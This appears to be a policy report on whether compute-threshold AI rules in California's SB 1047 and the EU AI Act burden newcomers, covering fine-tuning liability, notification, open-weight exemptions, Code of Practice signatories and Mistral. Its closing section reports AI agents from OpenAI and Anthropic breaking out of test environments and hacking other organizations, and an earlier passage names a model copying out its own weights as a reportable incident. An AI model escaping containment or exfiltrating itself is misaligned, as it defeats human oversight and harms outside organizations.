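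Under the June version of the bill, the original developer was responsible for every modified copy of its model until someone else's fine-tuning reached 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the compute used to train a model just above the threshold. Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior with far less compute. The Assembly committee's analysts compared leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens with the company's advice that about 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning, one 65-millionth as many, can start to alter a model. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across such a range.

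The August amendments eased the burden on developers without removing it. They replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, and limited a developer's responsibility to harms that its model had caused or "materially enabled". Harm done with information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. Lovely pointed out in *Lies and deception* that even the earlier wording had never required proof that a model could not be misused, contrary to Andreessen Horowitz's claim.

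SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. If cheap fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, a careful developer might have concluded that it could not publish the weights of a very capable model. The developer also could not have used a license to shift liability to whoever modified the model, because the bill would have voided such terms.

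The final definition of a derivative made this even less clear. It covered copies whose fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded the cheap modifications that worried open-weight developers most. It was probably a drafting mistake, and a court might still have held the original developer responsible because the harm could be traced to the covered model.

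The final text of the bill settled the dispute over the "kill switch" by requiring developers to be able to shut down only the covered models and derivatives they controlled. Wiener had written in July that the requirement would reach only models under a developer's control. But the June text, as Andreessen Horowitz noticed, applied that limit to derivatives and not to covered models themselves.

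Startups well below the threshold would have been exempt from the bill's duties but could still have been hurt through their suppliers. Bloomberg Law reported a fear that Meta and others would stop publishing weights to reduce their liability, leaving small companies dependent on closed models. Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, said the bill "might protect the Big Tech". The bill would not have covered existing open models, because they were all below 10^26 operations. Any loss would have come later, if developers had withheld the weights of larger models. Because the bill was vetoed, nobody can say whether they would have.

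### Which incumbents wanted the bill

Most incumbents did not support SB 1047, though they might have been expected to if it was going to entrench them. According to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern, and OpenAI wanted federal regulation instead.

Anthropic was more favorable and first offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* lists Anthropic's requests, which included abolishing the proposed Frontier Model Division, dropping penalties for violations that led to no harm or imminent risk, and deleting the rule that cloud providers identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. Wiener accepted the first two but kept the identification rule. Anthropic (2024) then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain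 of this.

Incumbents' opposition is evidence against the simplest entrenchment argument, that they sought the rule to keep others out. It is weaker evidence about the rule's effects, because a company can oppose a law that would cost it money even if the law would cost its rivals more. Meta, which publishes open weights, and Google, which provides cloud computing, each had a particular reason to object. Anthropic's support is just as ambiguous, because a company that already tests its models would need little extra work to comply, and one that worries about catastrophic risk would want its competitors to test theirs.

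The Assembly committee's analysis quotes the Chamber of Progress, a trade association, arguing that the bill would "entrench the largest incumbent players". It also lists several small AI companies among the supporters. Few of them were likely to train a covered model, so their support is little evidence of the cost to a newcomer that trained one.

### The veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* of 29 September, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He warned that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, so that a large system would face strict standards even for basic functions while a small one in a high-risk setting would face none.

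Newsom's complaint that the bill left out small models was nearly the opposite of the objection from startups and their investors, who feared it would reach too many small developers. The amendments that answered the investors strengthened Newsom's complaint, because after June the bill did not cover a model that cost less than $100 million to train from scratch, however dangerous it was. The March draft, with its benchmark clause, would have come closer to what Newsom asked for, but it was also the version most threatening to newcomers.

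The two criticisms partly overlap. Newsom was also concerned about innovation, and had said earlier that month that the bill could have "a chilling effect on the industry", ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures* reported. A rule based on use could also spare a startup whose product posed little risk. But a startup with a small model for designing proteins might be exempt under SB 1047 and regulated under Newsom's approach. The biological threshold in the 2023 executive order could also have covered such a startup.

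California's next bill, SB 53 in 2025, kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped the minimum training cost, and instead used company revenue to decide which developers had heavier duties. The argument about smaller developers came up again in 2026, in a federal dispute over lowering the threshold to 10^25.

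## The EU's 10^25 presumption: which models it catches

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has applied to suppliers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks. Its main compute threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the 2023 executive order and SB 1047, and it has no minimum training cost or revenue test. A run of that size costs about $14 million at the October 2026 transaction price, so newcomers are much more likely to come under this rule than under either American one.

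The act puts its duties on a model's provider, the company that develops the model (or has someone else develop it) and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The duties apply wherever the company is based and whether or not it charges for the model.

### The test in Article 51

Article 51 creates a more strictly regulated class, the GPAI model with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, an online edition of the law as amended to 27 July 2026, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The act presumes that any GPAI model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities.

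Compute is therefore only evidence, and the legal test is how a model compares with the best models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding but explain how the Commission will apply the act, acknowledge that this standard will rise as models improve, but the 10^25 threshold has not changed. Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023, was trained with an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP, according to the data used in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a 2025 forecast by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning. A model just above the threshold used about a fifth as much. By April 2025 two models had passed 10^26 FLOP, so the presumption still covered a model trained with less than a tenth of their compute.

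The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific advisers. The criteria it cites include the model's tested capabilities, number of users, scalability and access to tools. The extra duties begin when the Commission informs the provider, who can ask for a reassessment after six months if there are new reasons for one. A newcomer with few users is unlikely to be designated unless its model is unusually good for its compute. Stopping training at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP avoids only the presumption, and a model that matched the best available would still belong in the stricter class.

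### Notifying the Commission

*Article 52* requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model passes the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The guidelines expect providers to estimate the total compute before the main pre-training run starts and, if the estimate exceeds 10^25, to notify the Commission then. A provider with a lower estimate must keep tracking compute throughout the model's life, because later training can push the total over the threshold. The notice is short, giving the compute to two significant figures and explaining how the provider worked it out.

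The total includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even samples the developer throws away. It excludes the compute used for safety testing, failed experiments and generating synthetic data that anyone can download. When a model is trained on a stronger model's outputs, a technique called distillation, the total also excludes the compute used to train the stronger model.

That last exclusion helps newcomers. Suppose a newcomer uses a stronger existing model with 400 billion active parameters to write a trillion tokens of training text. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating the text adds 8 × 10^23 FLOP to the newcomer's total, or 8 percent of the threshold. The compute used to train the existing model, which may have been more than 10^26 FLOP, doesn't count toward that total.

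Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision. The guidelines allow a provider's best estimate to be off by 30 percent, so a best estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP is acceptable even if the true total is 1.17 × 10^25. This will make bunching hard to study in the EU, because a model with an estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 could be on either side of the threshold.

### The right to rebut

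A provider can argue in its notice that its model is an exception. The most promising argument is that the model falls well short of the best models. Under the guidelines, the provider should support this with benchmark results, or with forecasts of them if training is not finished. The Commission will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. It will not accept good safeguards as grounds for an exception, because it sees safeguards as managing a risk that remains.

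The option to contest the presumption seems to offer limited protection to a newcomer whose model used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and trails the leaders. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue until the day the Commission informs it that its argument has been accepted. Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify but sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, so a newcomer that wins may already have paid for much of the work it was trying to avoid. Even then, the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

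### Lighter duties from 10^23

Providers of GPAI models below 10^25 also have duties. Article 53 of the AI Act requires every GPAI provider to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. The provider must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU.

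The act defines a GPAI model by its range of abilities and gives no compute figure, but the guidelines treat a model as GPAI if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from a text prompt. To find a figure typical of models with about a billion parameters, the Commission estimated the training compute of eight models with between 0.6 and 3.8 billion parameters. The estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

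The 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose AI (GPAI) is a rule of thumb. A model that can only transcribe speech or only forecast the weather is not GPAI even at 10^24 FLOP, while an unusually versatile model below 10^23 can be. For this threshold, the Commission counts only the compute used directly to update the model's parameters, so generating synthetic data does not bring a small developer closer to it.

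A run at 10^23 costs about $140,000 at the October 2026 price, so almost any company training its own language model for sale will exceed that level. The historical data in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* include 54 notable models above 10^23 for 2023, but only four above 10^25. The exemption hypothesis is therefore of little use at the 10^23 level. If newcomers are not harmed, it will be because documentation and a copyright policy are cheap to write.

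### Relief for open weights

A provider is exempt from part of Article 53 if it releases its model under a free and open-source license and publishes the weights, architecture and instructions for use. It does not have to prepare either set of documentation or appoint an EU representative. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, because the weights reveal little about the training data.

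The guidelines define "free and open-source" strictly. A license does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires licensees to obtain a further license once they pass a set number of monthly users. A provider also loses the exemption if it charges businesses while letting academics use the model free, or if it offers the model only on its own website with advertisements. Providers may sell optional support or a premium version, so a startup can earn money from an open model and keep the exemption, but it cannot charge for the model itself.

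These exemptions do not apply to models in the stricter class. The provider of an open model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must meet every duty in Article 53 and the heavier ones in Article 55, unless it rebuts the presumption. Crossing the threshold adds more duties for an open-weight newcomer than for a closed one, because the open-weight newcomer also loses its exemptions.

### What Article 55 adds

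The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* has four further duties for GPAI models with systemic risk:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests that try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, from development through to use;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
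- keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure.

The security and incident duties overlap because a serious breach is a reportable incident under the guidelines. This includes someone stealing the model's weights or the model copying them out by itself.

Testing costs grow with the number of models, because a provider has to assess each model's risks throughout its life, starting with the main pre-training run. But some safeguards are a fixed cost, since the guidelines let a provider develop them once and apply them to all its models. An incumbent with five models above the threshold can spread that cost over all five, while a newcomer has to recover all of it from its first model. However, the guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after pre-training as part of the same model's life, so a newcomer does not have to start again with every update.

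Articles 51, 52, 53 and 55 have no exemption for small companies. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so small companies can be fined a larger share of their turnover. For a company with €40 million in turnover, the maximum is €15 million, or 37.5 percent.

The limited relief for newcomers came from the timetable. The Commission promised "particular consideration" to providers that had not put a systemic-risk model on the market before 2 August 2025, so that they could still release on time, and it could not fine anyone until 2 August 2026. It also said it would take into account that outside model testers were still few and inconsistent. Incumbents got a firmer concession, written into law rather than promised by the Commission. The act gives models already on the market on 2 August 2025 until August 2027 to comply, whereas a newcomer's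 first model had to comply on release. This advantage is limited because incumbents replace their models often, and each replacement has to comply on release.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, did not change this. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, it extends several of the act's measures for small and medium-sized companies to those that have just outgrown the definition. None of the recitals mentions moving the 10^25 threshold or exempting small providers from Article 55.

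### Modifying someone else's model

The Stack quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that many EU businesses modify existing models instead of developing their own, and that small modifications should not bring all the duties. The act doesn't define when a company that modifies a model becomes its provider, so the guidelines set the threshold at training that uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

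A hypothetical open model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, uses 6 × 2 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13, or 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts it in the stricter class. A newcomer that modifies the model takes on provider duties if it uses more than a third of that compute, or 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose it fine-tunes all of the model's parameters on 50 billion tokens of legal documents. This uses 6 × 2 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^10, or 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is a quarter of 1 percent of the original compute and costs about $85,000 at the October 2026 price. The newcomer is far below the limit, so it takes on no provider duties. To exceed the limit, it would have to train on nearly 6.7 trillion tokens, for about $11 million.

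If it did, the guidelines would presume that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the newcomer would have to notify the Commission and meet all the Article 55 duties. If the original is an ordinary GPAI model and the modified model stays below 10^25, the newcomer has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and data summary have to cover only the data it added.

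The limit can be lower when the original developer keeps its training compute secret. If the newcomer cannot estimate the figure, the guidelines set the limit at a third of the relevant threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or a little under $5 million of computing. For an ordinary GPAI model, it is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or less than $50,000. Compute is usually easier to estimate for open models because their parameter counts are public, though the newcomer also needs to know roughly how much text they were trained on.

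A newcomer can also cross 10^25 FLOP by building on a model that was below it. Under the guidelines, the compute used to train existing weights counts toward the total of any new model built from them. Suppose an open model took 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP and a newcomer adds 2.6 × 10^24. The addition is just over a third of the original compute, so the newcomer becomes the provider, and the presumption applies because the total is 1.02 × 10^25. On this reading, a company can enter the stricter class after spending about $3.7 million on computing, roughly a quarter of the cost of training a model at the threshold from scratch.

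SB 1047 was far more lenient than the EU rule toward companies that modify existing models, since it counted fine-tuning only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost at least $10 million. Still, the EU rule has probably caught very few of these companies. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, though the Commission expects in its guidelines that the number will grow as companies spend more compute on modification. The most likely cause of that growth is long rounds of reinforcement learning on open models.

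### How many models exceed the threshold

Epoch AI counted 30 models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025. Six of them had come out in the previous two months. Two of the 30 were above 10^26.

Later figures conflict. In April 2026 the compliance blog Tech Jacks Solutions attributed a count of 12 to Epoch, but a month later its *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) put the count above 30. Epoch had already counted 30 a year earlier, so 12 cannot be the full total, and the true number is probably far above 30. If developers had kept releasing three such models each month after April 2025, there would have been about 55 by the end of that year. Kumar and Manning forecast between 51 and 119 by the end of 2026, with a median of 77. A number in that range is a better guess than either of the blog's figures.

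These counts are of models worldwide, not developers. Kumar and Manning do name xAI, Inflection and the French company Mistral as relative newcomers that had joined OpenAI and Google DeepMind in training frontier models. Their entry is some evidence against the exemption hypothesis at 10^25, at least for newcomers who train large models from scratch. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets. That list is the natural source for counting the companies the rule covers.

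### The forecast to 2028

Kumar and Manning projected how much computation the world would use for AI, then divided it among models of different sizes, rather than simply extrapolating from past model counts.

They averaged two estimates of annual growth in AI computing, 6.3-fold from Epoch's historical data and 3.4-fold from a separate forecast of chip supply. They gave the lower estimate three times the weight, which produced 4.1-fold. They then assumed that 40 percent of the computing would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to research and to running models for users.

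The simulation divided the training compute according to a pattern from 2017 to 2023, in which models ten times larger received about ten times as much compute in total. In 2023, for example, 90 percent went to models within a factor of ten of Gemini Ultra. The share of each year's total that would go to the single largest run was a guess, so the simulation varied it from roughly 5 to 50 percent. A smaller share for the largest run leaves more for other developers and changes the counts considerably. In each of 1,000 runs, the simulation drew models at random within each size range until the compute ran out.

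The table gives the median results, with 90 percent intervals in brackets. The middle columns are running totals, and the last column counts only models released in that year.

| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
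| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

They checked the model against 2020 to 2023, and its intervals contained every observed count. They call this considerable evidence, but it is weaker than that because they had fitted the model to data that included those years, and some of the intervals were very wide. Epoch's count in early 2025 is a fairer test because the fit excluded data from 2024 onward. The pace of releases that spring pointed to about 55 models by the end of the year, within the predicted interval of 32 to 64.

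The totals include models sold only in China or elsewhere outside Europe, and some released before the duties applied, so they are not forecasts of how many models the EU will regulate. They also leave out modified versions of existing models and some models missing from Epoch's database, which covers only those that are notable for some reason, such as high cost or wide use. The omissions matter less near the frontier, where most models are notable.

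A moving threshold, like the one Heim and Koessler mention, would give regulators a steadier workload. Kumar and Manning suggest that a regulator could, for example, cover every model trained in the next three months that comes within a factor of ten, in training compute, of the largest model existing at the start of that period. At the median, this would add 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. The fixed threshold would add about 22 in 2025 and 48 in 2028, judging by the differences between their median totals. But under the relative threshold, a newcomer planning a six-month training run could not be sure whether its model would be covered, because that would depend on what its largest competitor released in the meantime.

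### The campaign to raise the threshold

Under Article 51, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It would do so through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that does not require reopening the AI Act. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI, also supported a revision, along with a way to rebut the classification. Article 52 already allows rebuttal, but only in exceptional cases.

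The Commission planned to brief member states on the subject in September 2025. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among that year's priorities and moved work on the wider criteria for systemic risk down the list. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) found that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to pass the existing threshold. The Commission preferred to keep the question separate from its broader simplification of digital law, so the Digital Omnibus left the threshold unchanged. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which the Commission's online edition uses, still has 10^25.

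Whether to raise the threshold depends on its purpose. The act's definition favors raising it, because the stricter class is for models that match the most advanced, and judged by compute alone, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP stopped doing so long ago. The argument against raising it is that a model does not become safer when someone else trains a larger one, and better algorithms are, if anything, a reason to lower the threshold. Bengio's support for a revision suggests that at least some people who worry about catastrophic risk find the argument for raising it stronger, or would rather have regulators concentrate on fewer models.

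European newcomers would probably gain from a higher threshold. No proposed figure is public, but 10^26 is a useful example because it would match the American laws. On Kumar and Manning's medians, moving to 10^26 would remove 53 of the 77 models covered by the presumption at the end of 2026, but only 84 of the 165 covered at the end of 2028. The hypothetical compliance cost of $5 million a year is about 35 percent of the price of a training run at 10^25 and 3.5 percent at 10^26. A company training at 3 × 10^25 would avoid the Article 55 duties unless the Commission designated its model. The Commission would therefore have to make the case for regulating the model, whereas the company now has to argue against it. If the company published its weights under a suitable license, it would also regain the open-source exemptions.

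The gain would be smaller for a company like Mistral if, as Clark guessed, it passed 10^25 in early 2024 and has since had to prepare for the duties. American and Chinese companies selling mid-sized models in the EU would also get the relief, as would the incumbents for their cheaper models. A higher threshold would help a French or German startup most if it had not yet trained a model above 10^25 and was deciding whether it could afford to.

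## What companies did under the EU rule

The AI Act's duties for GPAI providers began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In that first year, companies could sign a voluntary code, work out their own way to comply, or wait. By early December 2026, about four months into enforcement, the Commission had sent formal questions to more than 30 companies and was reportedly preparing to investigate two of them.

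### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, on 10 July 2025. The code has three chapters, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The transparency and copyright chapters cover the Article 53 duties, which apply to GPAI providers in general. The safety and security chapter covers the Article 55 duties, which apply only to the few companies with models in the stricter class.

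Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company can show that it complies with the act by following the Code. A company that doesn't sign has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The law firm Paul, Weiss warned that non-signatories might also face more information requests and model evaluations. This gives a small company with few lawyers a good reason to sign.

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that 26 companies had signed by 1 August 2025. The Commission's list from September 2026 has 21 full signatories. The well-known developers stayed, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha.

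By number, most of the 21 signatories are not incumbents. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI clearly are, and another four are large technology companies (Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and ServiceNow). The other 14 include Mistral, the Canadian developer Cohere, the German image-model company Black Forest Labs, the French startup Pleias and the Italian telecoms company Fastweb.

Their signatures are weak evidence about the cost of crossing 10^25 operations. Any current or future GPAI provider can sign, and a company with only small models can accept the safety chapter without having to do what it describes. Black Forest Labs' signature is therefore weaker evidence about that cost than Mistral's.

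xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety chapter and has to show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. When it signed, it complained that the copyright provisions went too far. Kumar and Manning count xAI among the relative newcomers that reached the frontier, so its choice is informative: it accepted the chapter that applies above 10^25 and rejected the two that apply to much smaller models as well.

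Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not listed as signatories either. Their absence does not show that the duties deterred them, because a company can comply without signing, or it may sell little in Europe.

If the entrenchment hypothesis is right, incumbents should find the Code easy to accept and newcomers should resist it. The pattern of signatures doesn't fit this well, because the best-known refusal came from Meta, one of the richest companies in the industry. But a company that signs may still find compliance expensive, and Meta could easily have afforded it.

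### Notifications and private talks

Much of the first year's supervision took place in private. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that the AI Office received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about assessing and reducing systemic risks. It also says that most of the relevant providers had signed the Code and were implementing it, but it does not name them or say how many models they had notified.

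The list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires the Commission to publish does not appear to be public yet. Without it, outsiders cannot count the newcomers above the threshold, see who has tried to rebut the presumption, or learn how long the Commission takes to answer. These details matter a great deal to a small company because its duties continue while it waits for the Commission's answer.

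In its FAQ, the European Commission told providers to send notifications "without any further delay" but was otherwise lenient at first. It promised to treat providers that had not yet put the whole Code into practice as acting in good faith, and it encouraged providers to talk to the AI Office informally while their models were still in training.

Bertuzzi (2026) reported in March that an AI Office official had complained that larger providers were hesitant to share information, including the mandatory summary of training data, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming. This may be evidence that compliance is not ruinous for small companies. However, the summary is one of the lighter Article 53 duties, and a large developer may have more to lose by describing its data, especially if copyright holders are suing it.

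The AI Office began sending formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers, calls the earlier supervision "very cooperative". The requests showed that the AI Office now expected providers to have checked which class their models belonged to and prepared their documents. Providers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about Article 55.

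Borak (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman saying that more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and training. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to describe their security, the access they gave outside testers and how they monitored use. Virkkunen did not name these developers, but said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them.

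The figure of 30 is therefore not a count of companies above 10^25. According to Euractiv, the copyright questions went to developers that had not published a data summary or had not answered informal requests. For most of these companies, the first formal demand under the act probably concerned duties that apply to much smaller models. A company that ignores the demand gets a second request and then risks a fine.

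Incumbents may also have had an easier transition than the timetable suggests, because the Commission's FAQ treats every version a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model. An incumbent could therefore release an improved version of an older model under a new name in late 2026 and still have until August 2027 to comply. Outsiders often cannot tell when this happens, because developers rarely reveal which pre-training run a release came from.

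### Mistral, a challenger near the threshold

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, is the most useful test case for the EU rule because it trains large models from scratch, sells them in Europe and has far less money than its American competitors.

Mistral does not publish its training compute. Clark guessed in early 2024 that the first Mistral Large had passed 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI later estimated Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, at about 2 × 10^25. That model has 123 billion parameters, so it would have crossed the threshold after training on 13.6 trillion tokens, by the standard formula. Meta trained its largest model of that summer on more than 15 trillion tokens, which makes Epoch's estimate plausible.

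Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, is harder to classify. It is a mixture of experts with 675 billion parameters, of which only 41 billion are active for each token. Mistral would have needed to train it on nearly 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations. The company says it used 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, which do arithmetic at the same speed as the H100. At 40 percent efficiency, they would reach the threshold in about 48 days using 8-bit arithmetic or about 96 days using 16-bit. Neither is unusually long for a training run, so the model could be above or below the threshold.

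If the training compute of Mistral's mixture-of-experts model is below the threshold, that would not show that Mistral was avoiding the rule. The design is cheaper to train and run regardless of the law, and developers outside Europe have adopted it too. Mistral published the model's weights under a permissive license, so it can use the open-source exemptions if the model is below the threshold.

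*AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), a July Reuters report carried by The Star, lists Mistral with Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among the companies whose models the act would cover. But the list covers makers of both systemic-risk models and ordinary foundation models, so it doesn't show whether any of Mistral's models counted as systemic-risk.

Early that month, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had joined the heads of dozens of other European companies in an open letter asking the Commission to pause parts of the act for two years, including the GPAI duties due in August. The Commission refused, and within a month Mistral had signed all three chapters of the Code. The Commission later proposed delaying the act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, by up to 16 months, but left the GPAI duties on schedule.

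The letter is weak evidence that Mistral expected the duties to be a burden. Signing a letter is easy, and most of the other signatories were large companies that use AI but don't train their own models. Mistral quickly accepted the safety chapter, which suggests it thought the burden was bearable, or at least that refusing would be worse.

In September 2025, a month after the duties began, Mistral raised €1.7 billion in a round led by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing equipment. The investors knew about the rule and still valued Mistral at €11.7 billion, about twice its valuation in mid-2024. The hypothetical compliance cost of $5 million a year would be about a quarter of 1 percent of the money raised.

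Mistral's success fits the irrelevance hypothesis better than entrenchment, but Mistral is only one company, and it is unusually well funded. A startup that had raised a tenth as much would spend 2.5 percent of that money each year on the same compliance work. Mistral also benefits from European customers who want a supplier outside the United States, and this demand might have outweighed a real regulatory burden. It also had large models on the market before August 2025, so it could use a transition period that later entrants cannot.

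Companies that gave up would be better evidence of entrenchment, but they are hard to find and their reasons are seldom clear. Aleph Alpha, once Germany's best-known hope for a leading language model, shifted in 2024 to helping businesses and governments use AI. Its founder said that having a European language model was not enough of a business. The change came a year before the duties began, and the cost of competing with much richer American companies is enough to explain it.

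The European Commission's page about GPAI duties now says that the 10^25 threshold is "currently under review". If the Commission raised it to 10^26, Mistral Large 2 would no longer fall under the presumption, by Epoch's estimate. Neither would Mistral Large 3, unless its training used far more data than usual.

### What the systemic-risk duties might cost

Neither Mistral nor the Commission appears to have published an estimate of what it costs a provider to comply with Article 55. The cost figures in the Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the act concern high-risk systems, because the proposal had no rules for general-purpose models at the time. The Commission says in its FAQ that it expects the Digital Omnibus to ease compliance for another 8,250 companies, but that relief does not cover Article 55.

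The guess of $5 million a year seems generous for documents, risk assessments and incident reports on a single model. At $250,000 per employee, including overheads, it would pay for 20 people. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the AI Office has more than 140 staff, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit. A newcomer spending $5 million would therefore employ about half as many people on compliance as the EU employs in that unit to supervise every provider.

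Testing and security could cost more. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, from the European Commission, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. Few startups employ specialists in all of these, so a newcomer would have to hire outside testers. Protecting a model's weights from skilled thieves may also mean changing how the company stores them and who can use them. A company that rents computing power relies partly on its cloud provider for this protection.

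Some of this spending would happen anyway. A company whose main asset is its model weights would protect them without a law, and business customers often ask for security and test results before they buy. Only the spending beyond that is a cost of the rule, and nobody outside the companies can currently measure it.

### Models kept out of Europe

If the 10^25 threshold discouraged entry, some developers might skip the EU or release their models there later. Companies have done both with AI products, but the well-known cases came before the GPAI duties and involved other laws. Google delayed its Bard chatbot in the EU in 2023 while Ireland's data-protection regulator asked for information. In June 2024 Apple held back Apple Intelligence features from the EU and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority blocked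 DeepSeek's chatbot, a clear case of a regulator shutting a newcomer out of an EU market, though for reasons unrelated to training compute.

In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which accept images as well as text, from the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. This looks closer to a response to AI regulation, but the compute threshold cannot explain which models Meta withheld. That July, it released Llama 3.1 405B in the EU, a text model that took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train by Meta's own figures. The smallest multimodal model was built on a text model with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Training that text model took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and training it to handle images would not have brought it near the 10^25 threshold. A company trying to avoid the systemic-risk class would have withheld the large text model and released the small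 multimodal one. Data protection is a more likely cause, because European regulators were questioning Meta's plan to train AI on people's Facebook and Instagram posts.

No developer appears to have said publicly that it withheld a model from the EU because of Article 55. This is weak evidence that none did, because companies rarely explain a product's absence in detail, and hardly anyone would notice if a small newcomer decided to sell only in the United States. There is also no official record to check. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports, citing the German technology site heise, that the Commission declined to say which model versions were available in the EU.

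### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first known targets are incumbents. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of test environments that summer and hacked other organizations. Bloomberg's sources said proceedings could open in December or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission confirmed only that it had sent both companies requests for information and was assessing their replies.

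Cornelißen reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control and mentioned the power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. The AI Office's questions covered security, including whether the companies tested models in environments the models could not escape.

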